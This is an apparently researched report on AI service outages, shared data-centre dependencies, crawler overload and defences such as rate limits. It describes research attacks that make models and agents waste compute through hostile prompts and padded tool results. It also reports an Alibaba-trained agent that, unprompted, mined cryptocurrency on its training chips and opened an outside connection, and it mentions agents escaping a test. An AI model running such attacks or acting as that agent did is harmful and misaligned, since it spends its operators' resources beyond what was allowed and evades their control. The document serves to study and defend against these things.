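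Claude failed again later that month, for longer and for a different reason. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) describes a network fault in the company's own infrastructure on 26 and 27 March that disrupted communication between parts of the system that serves its models. Engineers took nearly ten hours to resolve it, by moving the work to healthy machines. Customers got error messages both times. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports that complaints about Claude averaged 2,830 a day in March, three times the February figure, though some of the increase must come from Claude having more users.

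### Three failures on 3 September

The failures of 3 September overlapped, but the three companies described them differently. Most of the statements and times below come from WIRED and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

| Service | Began (Pacific time) | Ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An "infrastructure issue" |
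| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | An outage at SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 7:43 a.m. | 8:17 a.m., with more errors until 9:55 a.m. | A routing error; no cause given for the later errors |

As *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) pointed out that morning, outages are common, but it is unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to go down at once. People looked for a shared cause. The National CIO Review's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages* reports that Microsoft's Azure cloud had problems during the same period, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no major incident on the public status pages of Azure, Amazon's cloud or Cloudflare. Some users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google recorded no incident.

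None of the companies reported an attack. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, apologized to Grok's users and to "our impacted compute partners". According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), the company did not name the partners or say what had gone wrong in Memphis. Musk said only that SpaceXAI was taking corrective action.

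### Who the compute partners were

Anthropic was almost certainly one of them. SpaceXAI has two large data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. In August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed the second site's users as SpaceXAI, Anthropic, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Anthropic had also signed an agreement in May to use all the capacity of the first site, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. SpaceXAI did not say which site failed, but the outage took down Grok, so it probably involved Colossus 2, where SpaceXAI and Anthropic both had work running.

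The timing also fits. Claude's errors began seven minutes before Grok's, though Anthropic may just have detected the problem sooner. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's updates from that morning, records that Anthropic had identified the cause within 15 minutes of its first notice. Five of the seven affected Claude models had recovered by 8:25 a.m., while Grok stayed down for another hour and 40 minutes.

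A lab with machines elsewhere could recover by moving its work to them. Anthropic has software for this, which took years to build and distributes jobs among different chips and cloud providers, according to the company's stock-market prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). But Anthropic has not confirmed that the Memphis outage caused its problems.

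OpenAI's failure looks separate. Epoch AI does not list OpenAI as a user of either site, the failure started 80 minutes after Claude's, and a routing error could plausibly explain a half-hour outage. So two of the three failures probably had the same cause, and the third was either a coincidence or an indirect result of the other two.

### Renting from competitors

AI labs now commonly rent computing capacity from companies they compete with, as in the Memphis arrangement. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Colossus 1 had over 220,000 Nvidia chips, which Anthropic planned to use for its paying subscribers. The price for capacity at both sites is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). By October, after further deals, Anthropic had arranged access to as much as $120.5 billion of SpaceX's computing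 power through 2029.

Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* describes an agreement for Google, too, to rent SpaceX chips. It would use about 110,000 of them for Gemini from October 2026, at $920 million a month. The contract began after the September outage, so Google was probably not among the partners affected. If its chips are in Memphis, a similar failure today could disrupt Grok, Claude and Gemini at the same time.

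Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three have invested in Anthropic, buy its models and sell competing AI products. OpenAI has also long relied on Microsoft's cloud, and in November 2025 it agreed to buy $38 billion of capacity from Amazon over seven years.

These contracts give a competitor ways to reduce a lab's capacity without attacking anything. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". After an initial period, either side can also end the original SpaceX agreement with 90 days' notice, but SpaceX would lose a lot of revenue by doing so. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate from the filings that a single customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. Bloomberg has reported that this customer is Anthropic.

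Anthropic is trying to depend less on its rivals by leasing capacity in dedicated data centres that outside partners will build and manage. This would protect it from a supplier that wanted the chips back. A power cut or network fault could still stop work at any one of them.

### How one failure reaches several labs

A data centre's tenants share its power supply, cooling and network connections, so a failure in any of these can stop all the tenants' services, even if they have carefully separated their software. Ookla, whose outage figures IEEE ComSoc reported, also lists parts of an AI service that users never see. Some belong to the lab, such as the systems that handle logins and decide which machine answers each request. Others belong to a cloud company or to the networks that carry traffic to it. Labs that share no data centre may still rely on the same cloud company or network.

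On 18 November 2025, a Cloudflare outage made ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many people, along with a large number of other websites, because they relied on Cloudflare to pass on their traffic. The cause was an internal file that had grown too large for the software that used it. In its account of the failure, Cloudflare said its engineers had at first suspected a huge DDoS attack. A customer who sees only an error message has little chance of telling an internal fault from an attack, since even Cloudflare's specialists got it wrong at first with access to their own logs.

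Customers can also spread a failure by switching services. In June 2024 ChatGPT was down for nearly three hours, and Claude and the AI search service Perplexity failed the same morning but recovered faster, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). A news article shared by the forum user vtqhtr413 in *AI apocalypse?* suggested that the two smaller services might have received too much traffic while ChatGPT was unavailable. Neither article offers measurements to support this, but it is plausible when one service is far larger than the others.

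A ChatGPT outage could send Claude far more users, relative to its usual audience, than a Claude outage could send ChatGPT. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in April 2026, while an outside estimate gave Claude's app 20 million monthly users at the end of February. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had tried Claude during a ChatGPT outage, Claude would have gained 9 million users, nearly half its app's usual monthly total. If every user of Claude's app had gone to ChatGPT, ChatGPT's audience would have grown by only about 2%.

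This makes it unlikely that users switching from Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT on 3 September. Coding agents are a possible exception, because each user generates much more work and the gap between the companies is smaller. Codex was one of the OpenAI services that failed, but OpenAI has not attributed any of its problems to a surge.

### Crawlers that strained other people's websites

AI companies have also accidentally overloaded other organisations' websites while collecting training data. They use crawlers, programs that automatically visit web pages and copy their text and images. Most crawlers are ordinary scripts, not agents, but they send large amounts of traffic with no person watching each request.

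In July 2024 Kyle Wiens, the chief executive of the repair-guide website iFixit, complained publicly that Anthropic's crawler had hit its servers a million times in 24 hours. He said this had set off iFixit's alarms and tied up its engineers. The requests arrived unevenly, and iFixit logged thousands a minute for several hours. Spread evenly over the day, a million requests would have been fewer than 12 a second, which a large website should handle easily.

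The visits stopped after iFixit added an instruction to robots.txt, a public file that lists where crawlers may go on a website. Anthropic said its crawler followed such instructions. But a program can ignore the file, so it would not have stopped someone who wanted to exhaust iFixit's servers.

Wikipedia's problem has lasted longer. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025), the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, reported that its bandwidth for downloads of images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. It attributed most of the growth to automated programs collecting material for AI models.

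Bots made up about 35% of the Wikimedia Foundation's page views but 65% of the traffic that cost it most to serve. By those figures, a bot's page view was roughly three and a half times as likely to be expensive as a person's. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages, which are mostly what people read, in data centres near its readers. Crawlers request everything, including obscure pages that its central data centres have to supply.

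The extra load from crawlers mattered when human demand rose. After the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day, and many people also played a 90-minute video of a 1980 presidential debate. Network traffic doubled and filled some of Wikimedia's internet connections for about an hour, which slowed page loading for some readers. The foundation's engineers expected to cope with a rush of that size, and they blamed crawlers for having already used much of the spare capacity.

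No single AI company caused Wikipedia's slowdown, and neither the crawlers' operators nor the people reading about Carter wanted it. When several companies collect data, each for its own reasons, the effect of their traffic can look coordinated.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

In another accidental case, an agent misused its own developer's chips. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), who are affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describe it in *Let It Flow*, their paper on training an agent model called ROME. They were using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores.

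Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alerts about servers that a research team was using to train an AI agent. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first assumed that they had misconfigured something or that an outsider had broken in. But the alerts kept returning across several training runs, so the team checked them against records of the agent's actions and found that they coincided with times when the agent was running code and using tools.

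Wang and colleagues concluded that the agent had used chips meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, which raised the team's costs. It had also opened a connection to a machine outside Alibaba's network. Nobody had prompted it to do either. The researchers interpret the behaviour as a side effect of training an agent to pursue its goals with tools.

This is direct evidence that an agent can use up computing capacity for a purpose nobody gave it. It is weaker evidence of how much capacity an agent can use up, because the paper doesn't give the number of chips or hours involved. The agent also already had access to those chips. The organisation that lost capacity was the one running the agent, as was also the case when OpenAI's package service failed under agents' activity on 4 July 2026.

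The diagnosis matters more for attribution. In the ShadowRay attacks on computing clusters, outsiders had broken in to mine cryptocurrency, and Alibaba's firewall alerts must have looked much the same. The researchers could rule out an intruder only because they had a record of their own agent's activity at the time.

### Telling an attack from a surge or a fault

A fault, a surge in demand and an attack can all cause the same delay in a service. A fault reduces how much the service can handle. A surge and an attack both bring more requests, but an attacker sends them to make the service fail or to increase the bill, rather than to get answers.

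A server that can complete 100 requests a second takes four times as long to respond to each one when arrivals rise from 80 a second to 95, according to a simple queueing formula. It slows just as much if arrivals stay at 80 and a fault cuts its capacity to 85. A customer timing the responses could not tell whether the cause was a fault, new customers or an attacker.

The operator can see more, including how many machines are working and whether traffic rose before the errors began. But the order of events can still be misleading, because many programs automatically resend failed requests. A fault can therefore cause a jump in traffic within seconds, and an engineer who looks only at the total might mistake it for a flood.

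Telling a surge in demand from an attack requires information about the senders. New customers tend to use the answers, pay for more access or give up when the service is slow. An attacker may keep sending requests after the service refuses them. But a badly written program may do the same, and a careful attacker could imitate a customer.

Competitors and customers have to guess from much less information. In March and April 2026, many developers complained that Claude Code had got worse, and some suspected Anthropic of rationing computing power. An OpenAI executive made a similar argument in an internal memo, calling Anthropic's failure to secure enough capacity a "strategic misstep". Anthropic at first implied that users were largely responsible, but then traced the decline to three changes its own engineers had made, as Nolan reports.

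One of those changes contained a bug that made the model discard its earlier reasoning and used up customers' allowances faster than expected. A customer could have mistaken the faster usage for a thief using the account. The suspicion of a shortage also had some basis. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure at peak hours, and it had also introduced usage caps for those hours. Another of the changes, which made the model reason less by default, was meant to reduce delays and presumably saved computing power too.

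Companies could settle some of these questions by publishing more. A contributor to the Privacy Forum mailing list complained that none of the firms in the September outages had been forthcoming. That is slightly unfair to OpenAI, which gave a cause and exact times for its first failure. But "infrastructure issue" could mean a power cut, a software fault or an attack on a supplier. SpaceXAI may have told its partners more in private, since they pay billions of dollars for the capacity, but none of them has published an explanation.

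## Experiments that make AI agents waste computing power

In a laboratory experiment, researchers know who sent every request and why, which outsiders rarely know about a real outage. Several teams have run such experiments to measure how much needless work someone can make a model or an agent do. Their results range from no extra work to several hundred times the normal amount, largely because of differences in what each team measured and what it counted as normal.

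In 2021 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described "sponge examples", inputs that make a model use far more energy and time than ordinary ones. In their 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues sort later attacks by their effect on the model's output. In "overthinking", the model stays on its task but writes much more than the task needs. In "unbounded drift", it strays from the task or repeats itself, and may not stop until something cuts it off. Researchers have produced such waste in chatbots, reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), models that take images, and agents.

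The survey also lists the field's weaknesses. Studies use different measures, so their results are hard to compare. Many of the attacks require access to a model's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for commercial models. Most methods for shortening a model's output are designed to save money in ordinary use, not to resist an attacker.

### Long answers on small servers

In *ThinkTrap*, presented at a network security conference in February 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for short inputs that make a model write as much as possible. They first sent trial queries to eight models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1, through a commercial service. They capped answers at 4,096 tokens and recorded only their length. For every model, they found inputs that produced answers of about the maximum length.

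The study gives no figure for ordinary answers, so this part of it has no amplification factor. An answer of 4,096 tokens is not unusually long for a reasoning model. At the highest price on the team's list, $10 per million tokens, it costs the sender about four cents.

The severe effects occurred on the team's own machines. On one server, which ran a small model on four consumer graphics cards, the team sent ten requests a minute and let each answer run to 32,768 tokens. The cards' memory gradually filled, and after about 80 requests many others failed or timed out. Li and colleagues report delays up to 100 times longer than normal and throughput (text produced per second) as low as 1% of normal.

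The abstract mentions these failures straight after the tests on commercial services, so a reader could easily conclude that ten requests a minute might bring down a commercial service. But the team states at the end of the paper that it ran no stress tests on commercial systems and that its trial queries caused no abnormal load there. The paper also describes the equipment inconsistently, listing 16 chips in the introduction but four and eight in the evaluation. Inputs that the team had found for one model did not always work on unrelated models, where they mostly drew fewer than 800 tokens.

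Capping the length of answers gave little protection. On the small server, a cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and only a cap of 128 tokens (about 96 words) kept the service stable.

Li and colleagues tested two other defences on the eight-chip server, with a larger model. Software that looked for repetitive output protected the server for only a few tens of hostile requests. It also slowed the server from the start, because it had to inspect every answer. Fair scheduling worked better. It sent each request to the back of the queue after a fixed number of tokens, so no single answer could occupy the chips for long. The service kept running against one attacker, but customers' long answers were repeatedly interrupted, and many attackers at once could still have congested the queue.

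### Agents misled by what they read

A chatbot usually does wasteful work because its user sent a wasteful request, but an agent can also pick up such a request from the web pages, documents, error messages and tool results it reads. It uses this material to decide what to do next, and it can't reliably tell information from instructions. Someone who controls any of the material may therefore be able to lead the agent into extra work without touching its owner's account or computer. The agent is then compromised, even if it still finishes its original task. Its owner pays for the extra tokens, unless a flat-rate plan leaves the provider to absorb the cost, and the work occupies the provider's chips either way.

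Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied how one bad tool result can keep adding to the bill. An agent's software typically sends the model the whole conversation again at every call, including everything the tools have returned, and the provider charges for all of it as input. If the first prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T more, the total input over N calls is:

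total input = N × P + T × N × (N − 1) / 2

Suppose an agent starts with a 1,000-token prompt and makes ten calls. If each tool result is 500 tokens, the agent uses 32,500 input tokens. If each result is 5,000 tokens, it uses 235,000, about seven times as many. Making 20 calls with 500-token results multiplies the 32,500 total by about three and a half.

The researchers demonstrated the effect in a test of only eight sessions. In one session, they added 400 tokens of padding to the first tool result and none to later results. Each of the next three calls still carried slightly more than 400 extra tokens. When the agent's software removed such padding before the next call, the extra tokens disappeared and the agent still completed its task.

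Their main experiment covered 243 sessions with models from six families. They used their own accounts with commercial providers and limited their spending, so the harm they measured was to their own bills, not to anyone's service. In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. This ratio does not compare the session with normal use, because even a harmless session scores above one if it makes more than one call, and a session that opens with a very short prompt can score very high.

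At list prices, attack sessions cost 82 cents on average and normal ones 1.4 cents, a factor of almost 60. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40, and the most expensive normal one cost 2.5 cents. But the comparison includes only nine normal sessions, which involved a different task, and it ignores the discounts that providers give for text they have recently processed.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues compared attacks with normal sessions on the same four-turn schedule. After allowing for those discounts, they found that the attacks cost between 0.9 and 1.3 times as much as the normal sessions. Session length is probably the main reason for the difference. Across the experiment, input grew most when the agent kept going for many turns, so an attack that ends after four has little time to run up costs.

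Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, report a much larger factor when comparing the same tasks with and without a hostile tool. In their most extreme result, an agent wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per task with the hostile tool and 87 with the unmodified one, an amplification factor of 658. The smallest factor they found was above 65. The 87-token baseline is only about 65 words, so almost any long exchange would produce a large factor. At $5 per million tokens, 57,255 tokens would cost about 29 cents.

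The agents usually still got the right answer. One model succeeded on 96.2% of tasks under attack and 98.1% without it, so an owner who checked only the answers would have seen almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues ran these tests in a simulator on their own machine, with eight Nvidia H200 chips, and did not test a production system.

An experiment closer to ordinary use produced a smaller increase. *Clawdrain* (2026) describes an attack on OpenClaw, the agent tool that Anthropic removed from its flat-rate plans. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that the attack used six to seven times the normal number of tokens in a realistic installation with a real commercial API. This is the most useful figure for someone who runs an agent at home or in a small business, though it comes from one tool.

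### Budgets for agents

The natural place to limit an agent's spending is the software that runs it, often called the host, because the model isn't given the budget and tools have no record of the bill. Zhang, Xia and colleagues reported the problem to the maintainers of a toolkit for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The maintainers closed the report, replying that the host application had to control how much of a tool's output was passed back to the model.

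Few public projects on the tool side have their own safeguards against this kind of waste. The researchers read the full code of 95 randomly chosen projects and found a safeguard in 17, only one of which limited cost. Hosts might still have limits that this audit could not detect.

The team built a host that limits the length of the prompt, its growth from one call to the next, the number of tool calls, and total spending. When the team replayed 41 recorded attacks, the host stopped all of them at each of three levels of strictness. This is an easier test than a live attacker, because a recording can't adapt to a defence. Of 25 live sessions, the limits stopped 23, and a provider's own cap on message size had already stopped the other two.

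The limits also stopped useful work. In one test, the middle setting's cap on tool calls interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows, which needed eight to twelve steps each. The researchers replaced the cap with a rule based on how fast the prompt grew. This ended those interruptions and still stopped the recorded attacks, but the spending cap continued to halt seven of the 60 workflows.

In another test, the agent finished 13 of 24 tasks under a fixed cap of 10 cents. The cap stopped nine other tasks after the agent had reached nine of their ten milestones, which wasted most of the money it had already spent. With a flexible cap, which rose to as much as 16 cents when the host could verify progress, the agent finished 22 tasks. The larger budget alone might explain the improvement.

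An agent can also carry less text forward. Keeping every tool result in full raised the average cost by 21 to 36% compared with summarising or deleting earlier results. But when earlier results were deleted, the agent completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on them with each of two providers, compared with 10 and 11 when it kept summaries.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can recover after it interrupts an agent. The host divides a task into steps and gives each step one token budget, based on normal runs. It opens the next step only after checking a reliable record, such as an order database, and ignores the agent's claim to have finished. An interrupted step can draw on a shared reserve that is never refilled, so an attacker can't get a new budget by causing failures.

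The team tested the system mainly on simulated customer-service tasks for businesses such as airlines, shops and banks. With neither an attack nor the defence, an agent using a Qwen model averaged 179,400 tokens per task and succeeded on 76% of tasks. The table shows results for the same model under the strongest version of each attack, and the last column counts only the tokens above the 179,400 average.

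| Attack | Tokens per task, no defence | Multiple of normal | Tokens per task, with defence | Extra tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding in several tool results | 274,700 | 1.5 | 212,800 | 65% |
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | 5.1 | About 211,000 | 96% |
| False error messages | 218,300 | 1.2 | 207,200 | 29% |

The system worked best against a single huge result, which a host can easily recognise. False errors are harder to deal with, because real tools also fail and a sensible agent tries again. They added few tokens but did more damage to the agent's work. With four false errors per task, the undefended agent's success rate fell to 43%.

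In normal use, the defence changed total token use by less than 2% for both models in the study. It reduced the agent's success rate most under the heaviest padding, from 57% of tasks to 43%. Averaged over all strengths of each attack, the defended agent completed 55 to 64% of tasks with the reserve and 21 to 31% without it.

Chen and colleagues assume that the operator can define the steps in advance and check each one against a trustworthy record. That assumption fits tasks like changing a flight or refunding an order better than open-ended research, where nobody knows the steps beforehand.

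### Screening requests

*SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter meant to stop wasteful requests before they reach the model. The filter compares each request with known attacks, looks for fragments of those attacks, and then uses a second language model to judge whatever remains. When an attack gets through, other agents analyse it and update the filter.

The team measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. SHIELD scored between 95 and 100 out of 100 on four types of attack. An older kind of filter, which looks for unnatural text, did about as well against three of them but scored only 37 against the fourth, requests in fluent language.

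These scores don't measure how much computing power the filter would save, and the filter itself uses some. Each of the first two checks takes a tenth of a second or less, but the third takes 1.6 seconds. Legitimate requests have to pass all three, so ordinary customers would wait longer than an attacker whose request the filter recognises at once. The second model could become a target too, though Sivaroopan and colleagues suggest strictly limiting its output length. They tested the filter on prompts, not on the material an agent collects from its tools, so it is unclear how well it would protect an agent.

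### How far small-server results carry over

In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) questioned the assumption that one customer's very long answer delays everyone else. They ran a small model on their own server, using one Nvidia L40S chip and vLLM, a popular program for serving models. Even when half to three-quarters of the requests were hostile, other users waited only about 3 to 5.7% longer for the first word of an answer.

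The server processed requests in batches, and a long request held only one place in the batch while shorter ones came and went in the others. Wang and colleagues derived an upper limit on the average delay from one hostile request, for a server with spare places and free memory:

extra wait ≤ time to read the hostile prompt / places in the batch

The length of the hostile answer doesn't appear in the formula, so making it longer would not make other customers wait longer to start.

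This protection weakens when memory fills up. Wang and colleagues call the older attacks "largely ineffective" against modern systems, but some of their later tests show large effects. One older attack raised the average wait for the first word from 0.15 to 1.8 seconds, and another raised it on a different model from 0.13 to more than 10 seconds. An attack the team designed to target the software that schedules requests raised the wait on that second model to about 98 seconds, more than 700 times the normal figure.

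Spreading the model over eight chips neutralised the new attack. The team kept the attack's strength fixed, so the test shows the value of spare capacity but not how a bigger system would perform under a bigger attack. The server also lacked some protections that a commercial provider might use. It had no per-customer quotas or filter, and it served requests strictly in order of arrival. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that strict quotas, fairer queues and caps on length would each weaken their attack.

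Together with ThinkTrap, these tests suggest that free memory and scheduling matter more than the length of any one answer. A large provider has far more chips than any of these servers but also far more customers, so the multipliers from small servers can't predict the delay at a commercial service.

The survey's example of a large service running short of computing power is DeepSeek, which was disrupted after it released R1. Zhang and colleagues attribute the disruption to heavy traffic from ordinary customers and the unexpectedly large amount of computing that the model's reasoning required. They don't mention the floods of attack traffic that Chinese security companies recorded in the same weeks, so their account is probably incomplete.

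The findings about bills apply better to rival labs, because a customer's agent can run up the same charges however many chips the provider has. But a lab would lose money from these charges only if the misled agents were its own or belonged to customers on flat-rate plans, and none of these experiments measured either case.

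## How AI providers limit what one customer can consume

Commercial AI services use several of the defences that researchers have tested on small servers, along with others that depend on knowing who the customer is. They first filter incoming traffic, then check the account behind each request, then apply limits on speed, length and cost. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish many of these rules because customers have to plan around them, but they publish much less about how well the rules work.

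### Filtering traffic at the edge

An attacker needs no account to launch a simple traffic flood, so a provider has to stop it before it reaches the login page or the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both relied on Cloudflare, whose servers around the world receive a website's traffic, discard what looks like part of an attack and pass on the rest.

The filtering has to be automatic because an engineer who received an alert would usually be too late. Cloudflare reports that about 91% of the network floods it blocked in the first half of 2026 ended in under ten minutes, and that some record-breaking ones lasted only 35 seconds. Disruption can continue for hours after a flood ends, as network routes settle and programs resend failed requests.

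Cloudflare puts its network's capacity at 500 terabits per second, 500 times the size of a one-terabit flood. It can evidently absorb very large attacks, but its counts of blocked attacks leave out any that got through. AI services that use Cloudflare for protection also come to depend on it. When Cloudflare itself fails, as it did in November 2025, customers can be cut off from AI services that are working normally.

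### Agents that identify themselves

A website must recognise agents before it can treat them differently from people, or treat one company's agents differently from another's. Traditionally, it has had little to identify them by except the name a program gives and the network address it uses. A programmer can choose any name, and many unrelated users may share an address.

Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare began promoting in 2025, replaces the name with a cryptographic signature. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a known web address. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key. The website uses the published key to check the signature, which proves that the request came from that operator. The method builds on an existing internet standard for signing web requests. OpenAI adopted Web Bot Auth for ChatGPT's agent.

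The website can then set a separate limit for each operator. This would suit an organisation like the Wikimedia Foundation, which has to share its capacity between human readers and crawlers from several companies. The website would also know whom to contact with a complaint.

A signature proves who runs an agent, but not what the agent intends to do. Signing probably would not have helped Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and were not working through an OpenAI product. If websites start to refuse unsigned agents, honest operators such as students and small companies will have to manage keys and earn a reputation before their agents can do much. It is still unclear whether signatures have reduced overload anywhere.

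### Checks on who holds an account

Providers check customers through documents and payment history. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company is introducing identity and business checks for a few uses, through its partner Persona Identities. The checks are meant to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. When the checks became public in April 2026, TechRadar reported that some users worried about what would happen to their passport or driving licence data. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who people are.

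An honest customer can also fail the check because of a blurry photo or an expired document. According to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, users get further attempts and can then appeal to Anthropic through an online form.

A customer's limits can depend on its payment history. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a new organisation may start in an "Evaluation" tier with lower limits, which rise automatically as it builds up a record. The company describes this as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. Google requires $100 in payments and three days before a customer reaches its second paid tier, and $1,000 and 30 days for the third. The waiting period prevents a new account from getting a very large allowance at once, however much its owner is willing to pay. A legitimate start-up that suddenly needs a larger allowance also has to wait or ask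 for an exception.

These checks did not keep out the groups behind the copying campaigns against Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither company said in its account of those campaigns how many fraudulent sign-ups the checks had prevented, which outsiders would need to know to judge the checks' effectiveness.

### How a rate limiter works

Anthropic enforces its API rate limits with a method called the token bucket. The "tokens" in the name were originally permits to send data, but for an AI service they can stand for the text tokens that a model reads or writes.

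The provider gives each customer an imaginary bucket that holds a fixed number of tokens. Every request removes as many tokens as it uses. The bucket refills at a steady rate, but never beyond its capacity, so a customer who stays away for a week can't save up a week's allowance. If a request needs more tokens than the bucket holds, the server refuses it and the customer has to wait.

For a bucket of size B that refills at rate r, the most a customer can use in time t is:

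maximum use = B + r × t

If a bucket holds at most B tokens and refills at r tokens a minute, a customer can use at most B + r × t tokens in t minutes, because the bucket starts with no more than B, gains no more than r × t, and can't go below empty. Suppose a service has a bucket of 100,000 tokens that refills at 50,000 a minute. In ten minutes, a customer can use at most 100,000 + 50,000 × 10 = 600,000 tokens. A customer who has just emptied the bucket has to wait 30 seconds before sending a request that needs 25,000.

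The size of the bucket determines how large a burst the service accepts, while the refill rate determines sustained use. Over ten hours, the same customer could use 30.1 million tokens, only 100,000 of which came from the full bucket at the start. A provider can therefore allow the short bursts that honest customers often need without letting anyone use tokens that fast for long.

The bound applies to each account, so ten accounts with the same bucket could use up to 6 million tokens in ten minutes. The effectiveness of a rate limit therefore depends on how well the provider knows who holds the accounts. Anthropic sets its limits per organisation, and all of an organisation's API keys share one allowance.

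### What the companies publish

OpenAI says it limits use for three reasons: to stop anyone from flooding the API "in an attempt to overload it", to keep one customer from slowing the service for everyone else, and to manage the total load on its machines. The same limit serves all three purposes, whatever the customer's motive.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shares a rate limit | An organisation | An organisation or a project within it | A project |
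| Standard paid tiers | Start, Build, Scale | Build, Launch, Grow | Tiers 1, 2 and 3 |
| What moves a customer up | Usage history and account standing | Total credit purchases | Total payments and time since the first |
| Monthly spending cap by tier | $500, $1,000, $200,000 | An amount approved for each organisation | $250, $2,000, $20,000 to $100,000 or more |

Larger customers can negotiate their limits. Anthropic's "Custom" tier, for example, has no monthly cap. How a customer gets a higher limit can also depend on where they buy the service. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells users of its Claude Platform that they don't move up tiers automatically and must ask their Anthropic representative.

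Anthropic sets separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens. In the Start tier, a customer can send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 2 million input tokens a minute and receive up to 400,000 output tokens. The limits in the Scale tier are five times as high. For the Claude Fable 5 models, a Start customer gets a quarter as many tokens, presumably because each token takes more computing power.

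Most of Anthropic's input limits don't count text that the system has recently processed and stored. An agent that resends the same long conversation at every step can therefore send much more text than the stated limit. If four-fifths of its input is stored text, a limit of 2 million tokens a minute allows it to send 10 million. The limit therefore reflects the load on the chips better than a count of all input would.

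OpenAI also limits how quickly a customer's traffic can grow. Once an account reaches 1 million input tokens a minute, the company advises increasing use by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, growing from 1 million to 10 million would take roughly an hour and a half. A customer who speeds up too fast may get an error even within the normal limits. The rule gives OpenAI time to adjust to a surge of any kind, but it can turn away real users of a product that suddenly becomes popular.

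Refused requests can create more load if programs immediately send them again. OpenAI advises programs to wait longer after each failure and to add a small random delay, so that thousands of them don't retry at the same moment. It also counts failed requests towards the limit, which gives developers a reason to follow the advice. Different error codes show whether the customer sent too much or the model was overloaded.

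None of these limits guarantees that a customer can use the full amount. Anthropic calls its figures maximums rather than guaranteed minimums, and Google warns that actual capacity may vary. The limits can also interfere with ordinary work, as most companies using Claude reported in Futurum's survey.

### Limits on Claude subscriptions

Subscribers pay a flat price, which doesn't discourage heavy use. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits that would begin on 28 August, in addition to an existing limit that reset every five hours. Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps* (2025) reports that some customers had been running Claude Code day and night. One had reportedly used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan.

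Anthropic also complained about account sharing and resale, which it told VentureBeat "affects performance for everyone". It expected the weekly limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Developers replied that it was also punishing people who hadn't broken the rules, and some feared that long projects would hit the limit much sooner.

In March 2026 Anthropic began to ration Claude by time of day. From 13 to 28 March, its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) doubled the five-hour allowance outside the busiest weekday hours. Before the promotion ended, Anthropic also made the allowance run down faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that an employee explained the change on X after days of complaints and estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they had not hit before. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan were affected most, while only about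 2% of those on the $200 plan would notice a difference.

The weekly allowance stayed the same, so people who could work at other times lost little. Moving even a little work out of a busy hour can help a lot when a service is close to capacity. Anthropic hasn't published figures showing how much its service improved.

The company loosened the rules as it obtained more chips:

| 2026 | Change to Claude subscriptions |
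|---|---|
| May | Anthropic doubles the five-hour limits for Claude Code, and ends its peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max subscribers |
| 13 May | Weekly limits for Claude Code rise temporarily by 50% |
| 14 September | The temporary rise ends, and a permanent rise of 25% replaces it |
| 30 October | Verified subscribers to the $200 plan, now called Ultra, no longer have a five-hour limit |

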